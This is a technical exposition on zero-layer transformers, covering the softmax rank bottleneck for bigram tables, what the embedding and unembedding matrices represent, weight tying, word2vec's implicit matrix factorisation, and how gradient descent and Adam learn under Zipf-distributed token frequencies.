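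logit of b = q(t_b) − β × (product over all followers f of (t_b − t_f)²)

Here q is a polynomial of degree c − 1 that equals ln P(f|a) at each follower f. The product is zero at the followers, so their logits are correct. The logits of all other tokens fall without limit as β grows. The highest power is 2c, so a width of 2c is enough to approximate the bigram probabilities arbitrarily closely. If each token has one follower, the width is again 2, but the rows of W_U lie on a parabola instead of a circle.

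All tokens can share the same W_U in this construction, so a zero-layer transformer of width 768 could in principle match the bigram probabilities after every token with at most 384 different followers. Only tokens with more followers, such as common words and punctuation marks, can be affected by the rank limit on the unsmoothed table. As with the circle, the weights would be impractical, because the rows would contain 768th powers.

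In *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove a less contrived result, that even a random unembedding matrix allows accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for rather large values of m. They also derive a limit on how many probabilities any unembedding matrix can specify. A smoothed bigram table has a positive probability for every one of its 2.5 billion pairs, and reproducing all of them exactly requires the full width given by the rank.

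### Why truncating the log table is not optimal

The standard way to approximate a table whose rank is too high is the singular value decomposition. It writes the table as a sum of rank-one tables, ordered from largest to smallest, and the first d of them add up to the rank-d table with the smallest sum of squared errors. Applying this to the table of log probabilities does not generally give the best zero-layer transformer of width d, because training minimises cross-entropy, which weights the errors differently.

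Let δ(b, a) be the error in the logit of b after a. The loss above the floor for current token a is then

ln (sum over b of P(b|a) exp δ(b, a)) − (sum over b of P(b|a) δ(b, a))

For small errors, this is about half the variance of δ(b, a), with each next token b weighted by P(b|a). The total loss weights each current token a by P(a), so a squared error in the pair a, b counts in proportion to P(a) P(b|a), the pair's frequency in the text. The singular value decomposition instead weights all 2.5 billion pairs equally. Most of them never occur, so their log probabilities are minus infinity, and one would have to replace these with some finite number before computing the decomposition. The result would depend heavily on the number chosen.

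A new three-token text illustrates the difference. The next token is A, B or C with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 after A, with probabilities 0.14, 0.02 and 0.84 after B, and with equal probability after C. In a long text, A makes up 73% of the tokens and B 10%. A model of width 1 can predict the exact probabilities after either A or B while giving all three tokens equal probability after the other.

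| Current token for which the model predicts uniformly | Sum of squared errors in the logits | Training loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.6 | 0.51 nats |
| B | 7.0 | 0.06 nats |

The squared errors leave out each column's mean, which doesn't affect the predictions. Truncating the singular value decomposition gives almost exactly the model in the first row, because that model has a smaller squared error. But its loss above the floor is about nine times as high, because its predictions after the most common token are wrong.

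*Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles* (2013) discusses low-rank approximations of bigram counts, rather than of their logarithms. The best approximation under a generalised form of the KL divergence keeps the row and column sums of the counts, so a rank-one model predicts every token according to its overall frequency. Least squares does not generally preserve these sums. For logits under cross-entropy, no formula like the singular value decomposition gives the best pair of matrices, so one has to find them by training.

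### Does language need a high rank?

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the rank limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They considered a table with a row for every possible context, and proved that a model whose width is less than the rank of the log table minus one must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. They argued that the rank for natural language is probably high, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size, while models of the time had widths in the hundreds.

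"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" acknowledges that it is hard to prove that the matrix of log-probabilities for natural language has a high rank, but gives three reasons to think so. First, predictions depend on context in subtle ways. For example, "north" is often followed by "korea" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on US domestic history. Second, a low rank would mean that a few hundred basic distributions generate all the others, and neither linguistics nor cognitive science has a natural candidate for such a set. Third, a model without the rank limit did better. It computes several softmaxes from different vectors and takes a weighted average of their probabilities. The logarithms of these averages can form a matrix of any rank. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, this model lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of a strong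 recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters, which reduced the loss by about 0.05 nats per word.

The argument about "north" does not apply to a zero-layer transformer, which gives the same next-token distribution after "north" whatever the article is about. A bigram table could still have a high rank, but only if different tokens have unrelated sets of followers.

Later measurements have also covered longer contexts. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) counted which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens in three collections of text, and computed the singular values of the resulting probability tables. The approximation error fell by half with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, but became negligible only with 10,000 to 15,000. This would be discouraging for a model of width 768 if the error in probabilities were a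 good guide to the loss.

There are two reasons to doubt that it is. The first is that a table and its logarithm can have very different ranks. *Sketching Transformed Matrices with Applications to Natural Language Processing* (2020) gives examples where taking the logarithm raises the rank and others where it lowers it. If every token has a single successor and no two tokens share one, the table of probabilities has rank V, but a model of width 2 can come arbitrarily close to it. The second reason is another experiment by Godey and colleagues, who froze several trained language models and trained new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably only below a rank of about 1,000. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the loss began to rise only at ranks where even the best approximation to the original output matrix had an error of more than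 60% of the matrix's size. So a poor approximation in the least-squares sense can still give good predictions, although a width of 768 is slightly below the rank at which performance began to drop.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) used the training text to test the idea that language needs a high rank. Izzo sampled 83,963 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens from the Pile. Most long contexts occur only once, so Izzo grouped contexts by length and frequency and sampled from each group to include enough common ones. For each context, Izzo counted how often each token followed it anywhere in the corpus and divided by the number of times the context occurred. For a context of one token, the result is a row of the bigram table.

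To test how well a model could do if the rank limit were its only restriction, Izzo then fitted two matrices to these distributions. One had 2,560 free parameters for each context, and the other had 2,560 for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax of their product gave the predictions, and training minimised the cross-entropy. This is in effect a zero-layer transformer that treats each context as its own token. Its width of 2,560 matches that of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

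The fitted matrices came far closer to the distributions in the text than any of the trained Pythia models, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The measure was total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. A trained model's distance was at most 0.0056 on a fifth of the contexts, but close to 1 on others. Izzo concludes that Yang and colleagues' hypothesis does not hold for this sample, and that the rank limit explains little of the gap between the trained models and the text.

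Other causes account for much of the mismatch. Among the tenth of contexts that the largest model matched worst, half occurred no more than twice in the corpus, so their "distribution" was one or two accidental continuations that a good model should not reproduce. Common contexts with many plausible continuations were also difficult. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between the entropy of the next token and the largest model's distance from the bigram table was 0.81. Chance also plays a part, since Izzo compared Pythia models from separate training runs and found that they differed from each other, though less at larger sizes.

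Izzo warns that fitting 84,000 contexts is much easier than what the trained models had to do, since they made about 300 billion predictions in training. However, the sampled contexts together occur about 254 billion times in the corpus. Izzo leaves open whether the low rank would persist with many more contexts.

Part of the good fit would have occurred with any text. A context that occurs n times has at most n different followers. A width of 2,560 is enough, by the polynomial construction, to match every context with up to 1,280 followers, even if the contexts' distributions have nothing in common. In Izzo's sample, 31,999 contexts, or 38%, occur fewer than 1,000 times, so the rank limit could not have affected them. Many of the more common contexts also have few followers, because they come from templates and repeated computer code. The median entropy of the next token over the whole sample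 was only 0.24 nats.

Trained models also show low rank where their width does not require it. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines tables with a row for each history and columns for whole sequences that might follow, so the model's width does not directly limit the rank. The singular values of these tables fell quickly enough that the rank needed for a given accuracy would stay constant as the tables grew. This is some evidence that low rank can persist across many contexts, but it concerns the models' predictions, which may be simpler than the text.

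*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can express in practice, and also as an obstacle to training because the output layer compresses the gradients.

The 6,461 single tokens in Izzo's sample are the most relevant data for the bigram table. They make up 8% of the contexts and about an eighth of the vocabulary. Nearly all of them occur at least 10,000 times, so they likely include many of the tokens with more followers than the polynomial construction can handle. Izzo reports the low-rank fit for contexts of all lengths together, so it is unclear how good the fit was for single tokens. A direct test would train zero-layer transformers of several widths on one corpus and compare their training losses with the corpus's bigram entropy. Any gap that remained after thorough training would be due to the narrow width.

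## What do the two sets of vectors represent, and must they differ?

Every token in a zero-layer transformer has two vectors, its embedding in W_E and its row in W_U. If e_a is the embedding of the current token a and u_b is the row for the next token b, the logit of b after a is u_b · e_a. Since e_a affects only the predictions after a, it describes which tokens tend to follow a, while u_b describes which tokens b tends to follow.

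A token's two descriptions can be very different. "A" and "an" come after much the same words, so their rows in W_U should be similar. But few words can follow both, so their embeddings must differ. Similar words follow "am" and "is", so their embeddings should be similar. But "am" comes after "I" and "is" comes after "he" or "it", so their rows in W_U must differ.

A model as wide as its vocabulary could keep the two kinds of information completely separate. If W_U were the identity matrix, e_a would list the log probability of each possible next token after a, and if W_E were the identity, u_b would list the log probability of b after each token.

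Elhage and colleagues warn against expecting the unembedding matrix W_U to invert W_E, despite its name. If it did, the product W_U W_E would map the current token's one-hot vector to itself, and the model would always predict a repeat. For the model to predict "Obama" after "Barack", the row of W_U for "Obama" needs a large dot product with the embedding of "Barack", not with the embedding of "Obama".

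### Predictions fix only the product

For any invertible matrix M with d rows and d columns,

(W_U M⁻¹)(M W_E) = W_U W_E

The two matrices on the left make exactly the same predictions as the original pair, so a single coordinate of an embedding has no meaning of its own. M has d² entries, so at a width of 768 one can choose 589,824 numbers freely without changing the model's output. One can choose another d numbers by adding the same vector to every row of W_U, because this shifts all the logits after a given token equally and leaves the softmax output unchanged.

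Angles between embeddings are not fixed either. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) makes this point about word vectors. Suppose two tokens have perpendicular embeddings, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding three times the second coordinate to the first turns them into (1, 0) and (3, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The matching change to W_U keeps every prediction the same. Researchers often judge word vectors by whether similar words have a high cosine similarity, and Carrington and colleagues argue that some apparent differences in quality may come from an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions. Some relations hold in every version. For example, if two tokens have the same embedding in one version, they have the same embedding in all of them.

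A penalty on the size of the weights removes much of this freedom. In the three-token model above, the squared entries of W_E and W_U add up to 4.86. Dividing W_E by 1.40 and multiplying W_U by 1.40 lowers the sum to 3.93, the minimum possible, without changing the logits. After that, the only freedom left is to flip the signs of both matrices. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues point out in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) that at larger widths, such a penalty still allows any rotation. They instead fix the vectors of d words in advance, which leaves exactly one solution for the rest.

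### The connection with word2vec

Word2vec, a widely used program for learning word vectors, also works with a product of two matrices. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which table its usual training method factorises. The method gives every word w a word vector and every context word c a context vector. The contexts of a word are its neighbours within a few positions on either side. For each pair in the text, the method also draws k random context words according to their frequency, and it trains a classifier to tell the real pairs from the random ones. If x is the dot product of the two vectors, the classifier's probability that a pair is real is

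σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose a pair occurs n times in the text and m times, on average, among the random draws. The part of the objective that depends on its dot product is

n ln σ(x) + m ln (1 − σ(x))

This is largest when σ(x) = n/(n + m), which means x = ln(n/m). The random draws combine words independently, so m is proportional to k P(w) P(c), and the optimum is

x = ln [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − ln k

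The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair. It is positive if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance.

The proof assumes a width large enough to set every dot product independently, and it gives the best possible values rather than those that training reaches. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 1, the objective was 31% away from its optimum at a width of 100 and 7% away at a width of 1,000.

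A zero-layer transformer factorises a different table. Its ideal logits are ln P(b|a) plus a constant for each current token, while

PMI(a, b) = ln P(b|a) − ln P(b)

so PMI leaves out how common the next token is overall. In the three-token chain, the probabilities after B are 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the overall frequencies are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A softmax over the PMI values would give 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which underestimates the common token A. Adding ln P(b) to each logit as an output bias would correct this. Word order is another difference. Word2vec's contexts lie on both sides of a word, so "Barack" and "Obama" have the same PMI whichever comes first, while a bigram table treats the two orders separately.

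Noise-contrastive estimation, a related training method that Levy and Goldberg also analysed, comes closer to the zero-layer transformer. Its optimal dot products are ln P(w|c) − ln k. If the only context is the preceding token, these are ideal logits for a zero-layer transformer, with −ln k as the constant.

Levy and Goldberg's experiments also illustrate how little the product of the two matrices determines about the vectors. They used the singular value decomposition to factorise a table based on PMI, and tried two ways of dividing the singular values between the matrices. Splitting them equally gave much better word vectors for semantic tasks than putting them all into the word matrix, although the product was the same. Levy and Goldberg had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

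### Tokens with the same followers

Levy and Goldberg's derivation has no finite solution for pairs that never occur, because their PMI is minus infinity. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, studied what happens to the vectors as training pushes the logits of such pairs down. Like Izzo, they treated each context as a token with its own freely adjustable vector. They assumed a width of at least V and added a penalty on the squared weights, then let the penalty shrink towards zero.

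In this limit, the table of logits splits into two parts:

logits ≈ L_in + R L_mm

L_in is sparse and stays finite. Its entries are nonzero only for tokens that occur after the context, and they set the correct ratios between those tokens' probabilities. L_mm separates the tokens that occur after a context from those that never do. For each context, it gives all the tokens that occur the same value and every other token a value at least 1 lower. Among the tables that satisfy these conditions, L_mm has the smallest sum of singular values, which favours a low rank. It depends only on which tokens follow each context, not on how often they do. Its multiplier R grows without limit, so L_mm eventually dominates L_in.

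As a result, the embeddings of two contexts with the same set of followers approach the same direction, even if the followers' frequencies differ. For example, let the rows of W_U be (1, 1) for token B, (1, −1) for token C and (−1, 0) for all others. An embedding (r, s) gives the logits r + s, r − s and −r. Suppose B follows the first context 90% of the time and C follows it 10% of the time, and the second context has the reverse ratio. Then s must be 1.10 for the first context and −1.10 for the second. Training keeps increasing r, because this lowers the probability of the tokens that never follow. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is 0 at r = 1.10, 0.91 at r = 5 and 0.99 at r = 20, although the ratio of B to C in each context stays the same.

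Zhao and colleagues also suggest a simple approximation for sets that only partly overlap. Contexts have more similar embeddings the more followers they share, and tokens have more similar unembedding rows the more contexts they both follow, which agrees with the reading of the two matrices given at the start. Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and a width of 128, trained on a simplified version of TinyStories until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The similarities between its vectors closely resembled the predicted ones. The effect should be weaker in a large language model, which is far narrower than its vocabulary and doesn't get nearly as close to its lowest possible loss.

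### Using one matrix for both jobs

Many models have tied weights, meaning that W_U is the transpose of W_E. Ofir Press and Lior Wolf recommended this in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), after finding that it improved the predictions of several language models of the time. Tying the weights also saves V × d parameters, a large share of a small model's total. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 have tied weights, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 do not.

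Tying severely restricts a zero-layer transformer. Each token now has only one vector, and the logit of b after a is

S(a, b) = e_a · e_b = S(b, a)

so the table of logits is symmetric. The probabilities are not symmetric, because the softmax divides by a different sum for each current token:

Q(b|a) = exp S(a, b) / Z(a)

Z(a) = sum over all tokens c of exp S(a, c)

The frequencies of pairs in generated text are symmetric, however. Suppose each token a occurs with a frequency proportional to Z(a). The pair "a b" then has a frequency proportional to

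Z(a) Q(b|a) = exp S(a, b)

and the pair "b a" has the same one. Adding up the pairs that end in b gives a total proportional to Z(b), so the next token has the same frequencies as the current one. Every token can follow every other with a positive probability, which means that a long generated text always settles into these frequencies. The model therefore produces "Barack Obama" exactly as often as "Obama Barack".

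The two conditional probabilities can still differ. The model can give "Obama" a probability of 0.9 after "Barack" and "Barack" a probability of 0.001 after "Obama", but only if "Obama" is 900 times as common as "Barack" in the text it generates.

A tied model also tends to predict repeats. The squared length of e_a − e_b can't be negative, which gives

S(a, a) + S(b, b) ≥ 2 S(a, b)

S is positive semidefinite, so for any two tokens, the model scores a repeat of at least one of them at least as high as a switch from it to the other. Either "Barack" is at least as likely as "Obama" after "Barack", or "Obama" is at least as likely as "Barack" after "Obama". A different token b can be the most likely token after a only if b's embedding is longer than a's. A program that always picks the most likely next token therefore moves to longer and longer embeddings until it reaches a token that it repeats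 forever. In real text, an immediate repeat such as "the the" is usually a mistake.

### What removes the restriction

An output bias doesn't help. If β_b is the bias of token b, the same proof works with frequencies proportional to exp(β_a) Z(a). The pair "a b" then has a frequency proportional to

exp [S(a, b) + β_a + β_b]

which is still the same in both orders. The biases also cancel out of the inequality about repeats.

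Root mean square normalisation loosens the restriction slightly. It divides each embedding by its size before the unembedding, which scales each column of logits by its own factor, so the table is no longer exactly symmetric. The order of the logits within a column and the tendency to repeat stay the same, unless some of the normalisation's learned factors are negative.

A linear map A between the two matrices removes the restriction, because the logit becomes e_b · (A e_a), which need not equal e_a · (A e_b). With twice the width, a tied model with such a map can reproduce any untied model. Each token a gets a single vector of length 2d, made by stacking e_a and u_a. A moves the first half of this vector into the second half and sets the first half to zero. The dot product of the result with the stacked vector of b is u_b · e_a, which is the untied model's logit.

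*Rethinking Weight Tying* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of tying that applies a linear transform in front of the output matrix and the inverse transform to the embeddings. This keeps encoding and decoding consistent in a transformer with blocks. In a zero-layer model, the transform and its inverse would cancel, leaving the same symmetric table as ordinary tying.

The repeating text A B C A B C ... shows how much the different restrictions cost.

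| Model | Lowest loss, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| Untied | 0 |
| Tied, with a symmetric map between the matrices | 1 |
| Tied, with or without an output bias | 1.58 |

An untied model of width 2 can get arbitrarily close to zero loss, because each token has a single successor. For the tied model, replacing A with B, B with C and C with A leaves the text's statistics unchanged, and the loss is a convex function of the logits, so averaging the three relabelled versions of a table can't increase the loss. In the averaged table, all repeats have one logit and all other pairs have another, which can't be higher. The correct next token therefore has a probability of at most 1/3, no better than a uniform guess. A symmetric map can lower the logits of repeats, but the model still gives each pair of tokens the same logit in either order, so the best probability is 1/2.

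### Tied weights on a circular walk

Ziming Liu ran several small experiments that isolate the problem with repeats. In *Bigram 1* (2026), the tokens are ten points on a circle, and each step goes to the left or right neighbour with equal probability, so the best possible perplexity is 2. The walk looks the same forwards and backwards, so a symmetric table is no obstacle. Liu used tied weights and an attention layer that could attend only to the current token, which makes the layer a linear map. The perplexity fell only to about 3 at a width of 2, but reached 2 at a width of 4, even with 1,000 points. When the walk always went to the right, a width of 2 was enough for zero loss, and different starting weights led to different but equally good embeddings.

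Without the linear map, as Liu reports in *Bigram 2* (2026), the perplexity stays far above 2 at any width. One can calculate the limit. By the same averaging argument, one may assume that all embeddings have the same length and that neighbours are equally far apart. Let x be the difference between the logit of a repeat and that of a neighbour. For vectors of equal length, such a difference is half the squared distance between them. A token k steps away is at most k times as far away as a neighbour, so its logit is at most k²x below that of the repeat. The perplexity is therefore at least about

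exp(x) × (1 + 2 exp(−x) + 2 exp(−4x) + 2 exp(−9x) + ...)

This reaches its minimum of 4.13 at x = 1/2. The model then gives a probability of 0.40 to a repeat, which never happens, and only 0.24 to each neighbour.

Liu's results in *Bigram 4* (2026) agree with this calculation. The model applies two linear maps to the embedding and averages the resulting predictions. With both maps fixed to the identity, it is an ordinary tied zero-layer transformer, and its perplexity was 4.15, which is also the best perplexity for 29 points spaced evenly around a circle. With both maps fixed to minus the identity, so that a token's vector makes a repeat less likely, the perplexity was 2.01.

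When Liu trained the map at a width of 4, it came out nearly symmetric, as expected for a walk that looks the same in both directions. The model's performance depended on the number of negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions where similar embeddings lower each other's logits. Of twelve runs, the six with two or three negative eigenvalues reached a perplexity of 2.00, while the six with only one stopped improving between 2.10 and 2.13.

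Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, reached a similar result for word2vec. They assumed that word vectors are random and that a rotation or reflection turns each word vector into the same word's context vector. Because the PMI table is symmetric, each context vector must then be approximately the word vector with the signs of about half its coordinates flipped, given suitable axes. This would explain why word2vec gets worse when it uses the same vectors for words and contexts, since words rarely appear in their own contexts.

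### The two matrices in trained transformers

A transformer with blocks can compensate for tied weights, because its attention and MLP layers change the vector before it reaches the unembedding. Its two matrices still differ when training can set them separately. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared each token's embedding with its own unembedding row in several untied models and found them largely at right angles. The dot product of these two vectors is the direct path's logit for repeating the current token, so the direct path does not simply copy that token.

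The two matrices can hold related information even when their vectors are at right angles. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, made the same comparison in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The average cosine similarity was 0.01, but it rose to 0.44 after they fitted the best rotation from one matrix to the other, and to 0.57 after they fitted the best linear map. Much of the information that distinguishes tokens in one matrix is therefore also in the other, but in different directions.

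To see which directions the two matrices use, Elhage and colleagues combined the normalised embeddings and unembeddings and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Some directions were common to both matrices and others belonged to only one. In a zero-layer transformer, a direction that only the embeddings use would not affect the output, because the unembedding would not use it. In a deeper model, later layers can use it.

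A tied matrix has to serve as both embedding and unembedding, but it ends up closer to an unembedding. Lopardo and colleagues compared the tied version of OLMo-1B with the untied one. After a linear map, the tied matrix had a similarity of 0.72 to the untied unembedding and 0.53 to the untied embedding. The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, but GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied) showed the same pattern, and Press and Wolf had already observed it in recurrent networks. In the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient came from the matrix's use as an unembedding. Multiplying the gradient from its use as an embedding by five moved the matrix slightly towards an embedding, which suggests that the imbalance is a cause, but it didn't consistently improve benchmark results.

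Lopardo and colleagues also trained a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output directly from that layer's vectors. At the input layer, this amounts to a zero-layer transformer with a linear map in the middle. The KL divergence between its prediction and the final output was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. They caution that later layers may compensate for the difference.

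Guha found another sign of the compromise in the cosine similarities between different tokens' embeddings. Their mean plus two standard deviations was 0.21 for Qwen 3 4B, which has tied weights, and 0.06 for Qwen 3 8B, which has untied weights. Nearly all the models above 0.2 were tied, though a few tied models, including some from the Gemma family, were below 0.1.

Separate matrices do not always give better predictions. In *Leviathan*, Batley and Saha (2026) trained a tied model with 407 million parameters and an untied one with the same blocks and 611 million parameters. After 8.4 billion tokens, the untied model had a slightly higher loss than the tied model (2.801 nats versus 2.784). The gap had been ten times as large early in training and was still shrinking.

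## How does training fill in the two matrices?

Training starts with small random numbers in W_E and W_U and changes them to reduce the loss. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to every entry of the two matrices. At each step, gradient descent, the simplest training method, multiplies the gradient by a constant called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. For a zero-layer transformer, the formulas for the gradient are short enough to write out in full.

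### The gradients

Suppose the current token is a. If b comes next, the slope of the surprisal with respect to the logit of b is Q(b|a) − 1, and if another token comes next, it is Q(b|a). Averaging over the whole text gives the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of b after a:

P(a) [Q(b|a) − P(b|a)]

The logit is the product u_b · e_a of b's row of W_U and a's embedding, so the chain rule gives

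gradient for e_a = P(a) × (sum over b of [Q(b|a) − P(b|a)] u_b)

gradient for u_b = sum over a of P(a) [Q(b|a) − P(b|a)] e_a

The first line equals P(a) times the transpose of W_U times the difference between the predicted and the true probabilities. A gradient descent step moves e_a towards the rows of tokens that follow a more often than the model predicts, and away from the rows of tokens that follow it less often. Similarly, u_b moves towards the embeddings of tokens that b follows more often than predicted.

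In the three-token model, suppose W_U has its final values of 1, 0 and 0, but the embedding of B is still 0. The model then gives each token a probability of 1/3 after B, while the true probabilities are 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Only the error for A affects the gradient of B's embedding, because the other two rows of W_U are zero. That error is 1/3 − 3/4 = −5/12, and B makes up a quarter of the text, so the gradient is −5/48. With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves the embedding from 0 to 0.10, and its final value is 1.79. The size of the step is proportional to B's frequency in the text.

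The errors after each token add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The gradients for the V rows of W_U therefore add up to zero too, so gradient descent never changes the average row. Kar (2026) shows in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* that Adam, the most common training method for language models, does change it. In an untied model without a penalty on the weights, this shift doesn't affect the predictions.

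### Two matrices instead of one table

If a model stored all V × V logits directly, training would be a convex problem. The loss for current token a is

ln (sum over b of exp(logit of b)) − (sum over b of P(b|a) × logit of b)

The first term is convex and the second is linear, so the loss has no poor local minima. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value from any starting point.

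The loss is not convex in W_E and W_U, because it can be higher at the midpoint between two settings of the weights than at either setting. Flipping the signs of both matrices leaves their product unchanged, so in the three-token model an optimal pair of matrices and its sign-flipped copy both have the lowest possible loss, 1.41 bits. Halfway between them, all the weights are zero, the predictions are uniform and the loss is 1.58 bits.

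The midpoint also explains why training needs random starting values. Each matrix appears as a factor in the other's gradient, so if both are zero, both gradients are zero and nothing ever changes. A single table of logits can start from zero. Its predictions are then uniform, and after one step with learning rate η the logit of b after a is

η P(a) [P(b|a) − 1/V]

The table after this step is therefore made of probabilities, not their logarithms, and it gives more weight to common current tokens. For the three-token chain and a learning rate of 1, the difference between A's logit and the other two is as follows.

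| Current token | Frequency | Difference after one step | Difference at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.156 | 1.79 |
| C | 1/4 | −0.031 | −0.41 |

The predictions after A have covered 18% of the distance, and those after B and C only 8 or 9%.

When the two matrices start out small and random, the same table of slopes determines how their weights begin to grow. The weights along each direction in the table's singular value decomposition grow exponentially, at a rate equal to the singular value, so the strongest patterns among common tokens appear first. The three-token chain has only one such direction, with a singular value of 0.165. At a learning rate of 1, the weights along it grow by about 17% per step and take about 30 steps to become a hundred times as large. By contrast, a single table makes visible progress from the first step.

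### A formula for the early weights of a transformer

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, extend this calculation to transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. Their model has no learned embedding. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, so the output matrix has V rows and V columns, and without attention it would be a single table of logits. They prove that early in training, three statistics of the text approximately determine all the weights:

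- The bigram map is the table of slopes above, P(a) [P(b|a) − 1/V].
- The interchangeability map compares tokens by what comes before them. "Happy" and "sad" score highly because they follow similar words.
- The context map records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. It links "fish" with "pond".

After s steps with learning rate η, the output matrix is approximately sη times the bigram map. The matrices that determine what an attention layer copies combine the bigram and context maps, and they grow in proportion to η². The matrices that determine where it attends use all three statistics and grow only in proportion to η⁴. When η is small, the model therefore learns a bigram table before its attention layers have a noticeable effect.

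For a three-layer model, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem's conditions hold for only the first five training steps, when the predictions are still almost uniform. The formulas remained accurate for much longer in an experiment on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At the same learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, and the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35 nats. Removing the bigram component from the output matrix at that point raised the loss to 8.29, worse than uniform guessing. Removing the predicted component from any one of the matrices that control where the model attends raised the loss by at most 0.01.

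Im and colleagues also found a close match early in the training of Pythia-1.4B, which has MLP layers and a learned embedding. They could not compare its weights directly, so they measured the similarities between its vectors for different tokens and compared them with those the theory predicts.

### Why rare tokens take so long

The factor P(a) in the gradient is a problem because token frequencies vary enormously. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 32,000, the embedding of the most common token would then get a gradient about 32,000 times as large as the rarest token's, for errors of the same size. A higher learning rate would help the rare tokens but make the updates for the common ones overshoot.

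Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, proposed this as a main reason why language models train so much better with Adam than with gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which largely cancels a factor such as P(a). With gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. The researchers found the same pattern in image classifiers and linear models when some classes were much more common than others, so the effect does not depend on attention or language.

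Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, worked out how large the effect is in a simplified bigram model. The model is a full V by V table, where V is the vocabulary size (d in the paper), and its entries are used directly as predictions, without a softmax. Training minimises the squared difference between the predictions and the one-hot vector of the next token, so the best table contains the probabilities P(b|a). In place of Adam, they analysed sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same amount.

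The result for gradient descent follows from a short calculation. Under squared loss, each step multiplies the error in the predictions after token a by 1 − ηP(a). Suppose η is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token. Zipf's law then makes this factor 1 − 1/k for the k-th most common token, which therefore takes about k steps to learn. After t steps, the model has learned roughly the t most common tokens. Those tokens make up a fraction ln t / ln V of the text, so the fraction of the loss that remains is

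ε ≈ 1 − ln t / ln V

Solving for t shows that the number of steps grows as V^(1 − ε). For a vocabulary of 32,000, a table that starts at zero, and equally spread-out probabilities after every token, the remaining loss is as follows.

| Steps of gradient descent | Share of the initial loss above the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 4% |

For sign descent, the number of steps grows roughly as √V. It depends on the step size and no longer on the frequency of the current token. Once an entry reaches its target, it keeps jumping back and forth across the target by about one step. With V entries per token, this adds an error of about V times the squared step size, so the step size has to shrink as 1/√V to keep this error from growing. The largest probabilities then take correspondingly more steps to reach.

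To reduce the loss to 10% of its initial value, gradient descent needs about eight times as many steps when the vocabulary is ten times as large, while sign descent needs only about three times as many. Sign descent has this advantage only for errors ε below one half, because above that gradient descent's V to the power 1 − ε grows more slowly than sign descent's square root of V. In slides from May, Kunstner (2026) puts the speed-up at about 100 times for a vocabulary of 10,000, which is the ratio of V to its square root and applies in the limit of very small errors. At an error of 10%, the same formulas give a factor of about 40, ignoring constants. According to the slides, the advantage is specific to Zipf's law.

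Real text follows Zipf's law only approximately, so Kunstner and Bach also used word and bigram frequencies from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, with vocabularies of up to about 32,000 tokens. They put these frequencies into exact formulas for the loss after a given number of training steps, rather than training a model on the text. This tests the assumption that frequencies follow Zipf's law, but not the simplifications in the model.

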